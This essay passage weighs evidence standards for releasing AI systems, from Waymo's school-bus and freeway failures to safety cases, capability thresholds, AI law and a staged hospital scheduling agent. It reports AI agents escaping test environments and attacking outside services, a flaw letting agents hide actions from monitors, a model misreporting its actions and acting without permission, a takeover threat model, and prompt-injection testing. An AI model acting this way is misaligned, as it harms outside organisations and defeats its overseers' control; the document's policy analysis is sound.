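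Crash figures also leave out dangerous behaviour that injures no one. By December 2025, a school district in Austin had recorded 20 incidents in which Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the latest incident came after a software update that Waymo said had fixed the problem. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, but the company refused.

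In January 2026, a Waymo car stopped and asked a remote worker whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), six vehicles, including the Waymo car, passed the bus without a crash. The failure involved a person as well as software, so a test of the software alone could have missed it.

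In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles over school bus safety violations. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, began examining whether the fix had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected vehicle. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March.

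The company had a similar problem with freeway construction zones. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* gives the sequence:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Waymo began offering driverless rides on California freeways |
| May 2026 | It paused them after cars tried to drive through construction sites |
| June 2026 | It recalled about 3,800 vehicles |
| July 2026 | It returned to freeways |
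| November 2026 | California banned its driverless cars from freeways after further incidents |

Waymo says the November incidents caused no injuries or collisions. But in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the state's regulator says they happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective measures. Finding the failure through use therefore didn't enable Waymo to fix it quickly, even though it controlled every car and had a strong incentive to do so.

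California's response to Waymo was narrower than its response to Cruise. Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets, and *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company is continuing freeway tests with trained people behind the wheel. To regain freeway access in California, Waymo has to show that its corrections work. The state could reverse this one stage of the release because freeway driving had its own permission.

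### What differs for general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI has the advantage that a developer hosting its own model can replace it within days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, while some medical device recalls stay open for years. Most of the differences in the table, though, make it harder to apply the lessons of these fields to AI.

| Difference | Drugs, devices and cars | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
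| No fixed use | Regulators can approve a drug for one disease or restrict a car to certain roads. | People use the same model for recipes, legal advice and computer code, so good results in one task may not carry over to another. |
| Frequent changes | A drug's active ingredient stays the same. Car software changes, which already complicates Waymo's figures. | A developer may replace a model before a long study of it has finished. |
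| Adversaries | Most failures in these fields happen without anyone trying to cause them. | Attackers look for weaknesses, so a low failure rate can rise as soon as one of them finds a new trick. |
| Effects on people who are not users | Cars can injure bystanders, but crash reports include them. | Someone who loses a job or money because of a model's output may not know that a model was involved, and so can't report it. |

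## How much research is enough, and at which stage

Drug and car regulators mostly control when a product reaches the public. AI models have harmed outsiders before being released, so people who want research to come before release also have to say where that research should happen and what the model can access while researchers study it.

### Harm before release

A test just before release comes too late to prevent harm during a model's development or internal use. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, warns of several such risks. Thieves might steal a model's weights, or employees might secretly misuse it. A model working as an agent might also pursue a goal nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's computers.

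METR also points out that training a model is harder to reverse than using it. A company can end the risks of public or internal use by switching the model off, but somebody could still steal the weights. METR considers testing before release necessary but not enough. It wants developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, test it before staff use it widely, and secure its weights before building anything more powerful. It also wants them to tell the public how they manage the risks of unreleased models.

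The incidents of 2026 support METR's argument. In July, OpenAI agents under test broke out of a controlled environment and attacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had not released the model responsible. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

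Research on a capable model exposes people to risk, including people who never agreed to take part. If "research first" means running many more hacking tests in badly secured laboratories, it could make the public less safe.

Before the July attack, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and its most advanced reinforcement learning, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also began monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the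 activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

These changes did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models until 1 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them leave their test environments and reach the internet.

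OpenAI says it repaired the flaws, and it now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access. It has also built a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

It is reassuring that OpenAI looked for these flaws before it resumed training, but outsiders still can't confirm all the repairs. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found separate weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified this.

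Cutting a laboratory off from the internet makes its tests less realistic, but that seems worth accepting when the model being tested can break into other companies' systems.

### The danger of long internal use

If internal use is dangerous, holding back a finished model may be the wrong precaution. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the summer of 2026, argues that delaying release can make an AI takeover more likely unless the company also slows its development and internal use of AI. The argument runs roughly as follows:

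1. A company uses an unreleased model to do AI research, and the model helps to build its successor.
2. If the model has goals nobody intended, or serves only a few people, it can build a successor that shares those goals.
3. By the time the company tests the successor for release, it may be capable enough to appear safe or to escape.
4. Delaying release does nothing about this, and it leaves outsiders less aware of what AI can do and less able to prepare.

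The essay's main example is Claude Mythos. Anthropic began using it internally on 24 February 2026 and still had not released it to the public four months later. The author thinks the risk of a catastrophe from models at that level was quite low, and that Anthropic should therefore have released Mythos soon after training.

One objection is that release gives the model to criminals too. The author concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that release may do more harm by speeding up other companies' AI research. The essay appeared before the attack on Hugging Face and before OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the company's critical level for hacking. Its claim that current models pose little risk is harder to defend for Astra.

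The best objection is that a company can make people aware of a model without letting everyone use it, by publishing what the model can do and giving outside researchers access. The public learned much about what OpenAI's unreleased agents could do from reports on the July attack. The author replies that limited access misses most of the benefits, because only wide use reveals a model's true capabilities. This is plausible for office work, but less so for hacking, which a small group of experts can test.

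Even with disclosure, only the company could use the model, which matters if the worry is that a few people will gain too much power. Even so, the argument supports strict checks before internal use more strongly than it supports early release. The author would prefer companies to release models that can nearly automate AI research before using them for that research, and adds that a model too dangerous for either may be too dangerous to train.

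### Four standards

Whichever stage a developer has reached, somebody has to decide whether it knows enough to continue. The table compares four standards for that decision.

| Standard | Who judges | What counts as evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof or scientific consensus | Experts in general, though nobody has the authority to declare that they agree | Theory and experiments that most experts accept | Experts may never agree, or may agree only after somebody has built the dangerous system |
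| Safety case | The developer's managers, sometimes with outside reviewers | A written argument supported by tests, monitoring records and attempts to refute it | The argument may be persuasive but leave out the threat that matters |
| Capability thresholds | Usually the developer, under its own framework | Tests of what the model can do | The tests may miss an ability, or the developer may move the threshold |
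| Staged release with conditions for stopping | Whoever controls the next step | Results from the previous step | The conditions may be vague, or the harm too rare or slow to appear in time |

Requiring proof or consensus makes the most sense where a mistake would be permanent and enormous. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for consensus, and some opponents of current AI development want an international ban until there is a science of building powerful AI safely. That standard would be excessive for an assistant that drafts letters.

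#### Safety cases

Makers of safety-critical systems have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Each case covers a particular context, so a good argument for letting a model summarise web pages gives little support for letting it make bank transfers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

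OpenAI proposed safety cases for training in September 2026. Its guidelines cover three protections: training the model to behave well, containing it and monitoring it. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the review process. A member of another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time, and the company has to publish its findings after investigating a serious incident.

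These are good rules, particularly the one on dissent. But The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

The people with vetoes also all work in senior jobs at the same company. If three reviewers each had a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would spot it 87.5% of the time if their judgements were independent, but that figure could be close to 50% if they shared the same blind spots. Mowshowitz would extend the veto to the board and to technical staff. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he also says a model's attempt to misbehave should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. That seems right,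 since otherwise an effective safeguard would hide evidence that the model tries to misbehave.

The most thorough criticism is Westover's *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), which considers a scheme in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and halt development if it can't. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the auditors judge every deployment correctly, thieves could steal the model, or the method for making it, before it is deployed.

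Westover also argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under great pressure to approve models, so companies might carry on as before, but with official approval. A strict scheme could also discourage companies from running risky tests, leaving everyone less aware of what their models can do.

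OpenAI's version applies during training, which partly answers the complaint about braking late but not the one about judgement. Westover's stopgaps include a rule that companies may not use a model for AI research until six months after making it. This is much easier to check than a safety case, because an auditor needs only the date the model was made and a record of its use. The rule would delay harmless research as well as dangerous research, but he accepts that delay because he thinks there is already enough evidence that full speed is unsafe.

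Outside reviewers could make safety cases more credible. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not produce it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

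OpenAI's terms for Apollo are better than many outside testers get. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

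#### Capability thresholds

Many AI companies publish if-then commitments that use capability thresholds as triggers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three companies' policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if their safeguards were inadequate.

Thresholds have affected what companies do. When OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached the critical level for hacking, it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. But the threshold took effect only after a different model had attacked Hugging Face, so it did not prevent that attack, the year's best-known incident.

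Testers may also underestimate a model's capabilities. Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no group of testers can find everything that internet users will, so developers should act at a lower level of measured capability. He also likes separate thresholds for deployment and further training, which let a company withhold a model from the public at one level and stop improving it at another.

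Developers can also rewrite the framework. In 2025, according to Fortune, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework covered. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

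A company may have good reasons for such a change, since pausing alone could let a less careful rival take the lead. But a pledge that the company can set aside under competitive pressure offers the least protection when people most need it. Anthropic's six-week delay in November shows that it may still choose to pause, though outsiders can't rely on it to do so.

Shared thresholds would reduce the problem. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with companies showing that their safeguards are adequate before each limit is crossed. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that actually come next, its perplexity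 is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, which is equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

A single number such as perplexity is attractive because a regulator could write it into a rule. But OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. A company could stay within a perplexity limit while making its model much better at hacking, so the rule would also need to require direct tests of dangerous abilities.

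#### Staged release

Staged release doesn't require anyone to be right about a model in advance, as long as each step is small enough that a mistake would be survivable. Economists' adaptive speed limits work similarly, with the cap rising only after good news.

OpenAI's current policy has three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during research, when it is less sure of a model's alignment. As access widens, it relies more on alignment and on controls built into the product. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

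OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra at the internal testing stage. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the *Wall Street Journal*, which Mowshowitz quotes, that the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had or hadn't done, and more prone to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said the cancellation was separate from its pause in training.

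OpenAI's decision to cancel the release is good evidence that a commercial developer will sometimes stop. It would be better evidence if OpenAI had published a pass mark beforehand, because outsiders could then check whether the company had followed a rule. The underlying model also still exists. OpenAI hopes to train it further and use it for later versions of GPT-6, so the checks on research and internal use still matter.

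A developer can combine several of these standards, using a threshold to decide when a safety case is needed and staged release to limit the damage if the safety case is wrong. That combination is demanding enough for most hosted products. It gives much less protection for published weights, which nobody can recall, or for a system that might kill everyone. The argument for requiring something close to consensus is strongest in those two cases.

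### What the law requires

Most legal duties apply at release, though some begin earlier and others continue afterwards. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to AI Futures Notes, to offer such a model in the EU, the developer must notify the authorities, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, and meet cybersecurity requirements. The Act also requires developers to report serious incidents after release.

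California's SB 53 covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Before releasing such a model, a developer must publish a report on its assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of any outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act has the same requirements and takes effect at the start of 2027. Both states also require developers to report serious safety incidents.

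These laws give outsiders something to check, but they don't set one level of safety that every model must reach. A developer could publish an honest assessment of a substantial risk and then argue that the benefits justify it.

Internal use gets less attention than external deployment. The Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, May 2026) explains how the company's practices fit the European and Californian rules. Its risk assessments cover externally deployed models, but they cover internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model evading oversight. OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, includes internal practices that go beyond legal requirements, so the company can change them more freely.

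AI Futures Notes warns that such rules could backfire by delaying public release while companies keep using the same models internally. Legislators could avoid this by applying the duties when staff first use a model for real work. They could also require reports of incidents in laboratories as well as in products.

After harm occurs, the remaining option is to go to court. California alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that 80 incidents showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. Florida's attorney general has asked for an emergency order to halt development of ChatGPT until outsiders have approved its safeguards. Mowshowitz is unsure whether Florida's case has merit. A court can stop a company that ignores its own policy, but it usually acts only after somebody finds the failure and brings a case.

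### An agent for hospital scheduling

To see how a staged release could work, suppose a hospital wants to buy an agent that books outpatient appointments. Most mistakes would be a nuisance, such as a physiotherapy session at an awkward time. The worst would be to put a patient with suspected cancer in the routine queue, because correcting the booking later wouldn't undo three months of tumour growth. The agent also reads letters from outside the hospital, so somebody could try to move a relative up the list through prompt injection.

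The hospital sets the following conditions before it starts. A doctor gives every urgent referral a deadline.

| Step | What the agent may do | What it must achieve to move on | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Old records | Book 3,000 past urgent referrals and 20,000 routine ones in a copy of the system with no internet access | No urgent booking after its deadline, and no change to a booking from any of 300 planted instructions | One failure of either kind, or any attempt to leave the copy |
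| 2. Silent trial, 8 weeks | Read live requests and suggest times that only the evaluators see | Fewer mistakes than the clerks make on the same requests | One urgent suggestion after its deadline |
| 3. Clerks approve, 12 weeks | Suggest times, which a clerk accepts or changes | Clerks catch at least 45 of 50 deliberately wrong suggestions | Clerks catch fewer than 45, or a patient receives someone else's details |
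| 4. Two clinics, 6 months | Book up to 50 routine appointments a day alone, but cancel none | No more missed appointments than in similar clinics that use clerks | One booking after a date set by a doctor, or a rise of 2 percentage points in missed appointments |
| 5. Whole hospital | Book routine appointments alone, while clerks handle urgent ones | A monthly review | The same failures as in step 4, or a new version of the model |

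The hospital uses old records first because live trials produce evidence too slowly. If it receives 100 urgent referrals a week, the eight-week silent trial covers only 800. Even if the agent handles all 800 without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, by the rule of three. Testing it on 3,000 old referrals without a failure lowers that limit to 0.1% and puts no patient at risk. Collecting that many live would take 30 weeks. The hospital still needs the silent trial because old records can't show how the agent handles a new clinic or a new kind of letter.

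Stopping after one failure is strict but justified. An agent that misplaces one urgent referral in 500 has less than a 1% chance of getting through 3,000 without a mistake. An agent that misplaces only one in 10,000 still has about a 26% chance of failing, so the hospital will sometimes stop a good agent. The hospital loses a few weeks when that happens, but a patient could die if it passes a bad one.

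After a stop, the evaluators find the cause and repeat the step with different records. If they reran the same test until the agent passed, a bad agent might eventually pass by luck. Resisting the 300 planted instructions also wouldn't prove that the agent is safe from prompt injection, since a real attacker may write one that the test didn't include. Ordinary software therefore prevents the agent from changing a doctor's deadline, whatever instructions a letter contains.

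Step 3 includes deliberately wrong suggestions to test whether the clerks are still reading them. A separate program removes these suggestions before they become real bookings. In step 4, the hospital checks missed appointments separately for patients who need an interpreter or don't use email, because a good average could hide a bad result for them.

The hospital's head of patient safety, who is not responsible for the savings the agent is supposed to produce, decides when to move to the next step. The hospital tells patients that software may book their appointment, and they can ask for a clerk instead. Two clerks keep booking routine appointments by hand even in step 5, so the hospital can switch the agent off on a Monday morning and still see its patients.
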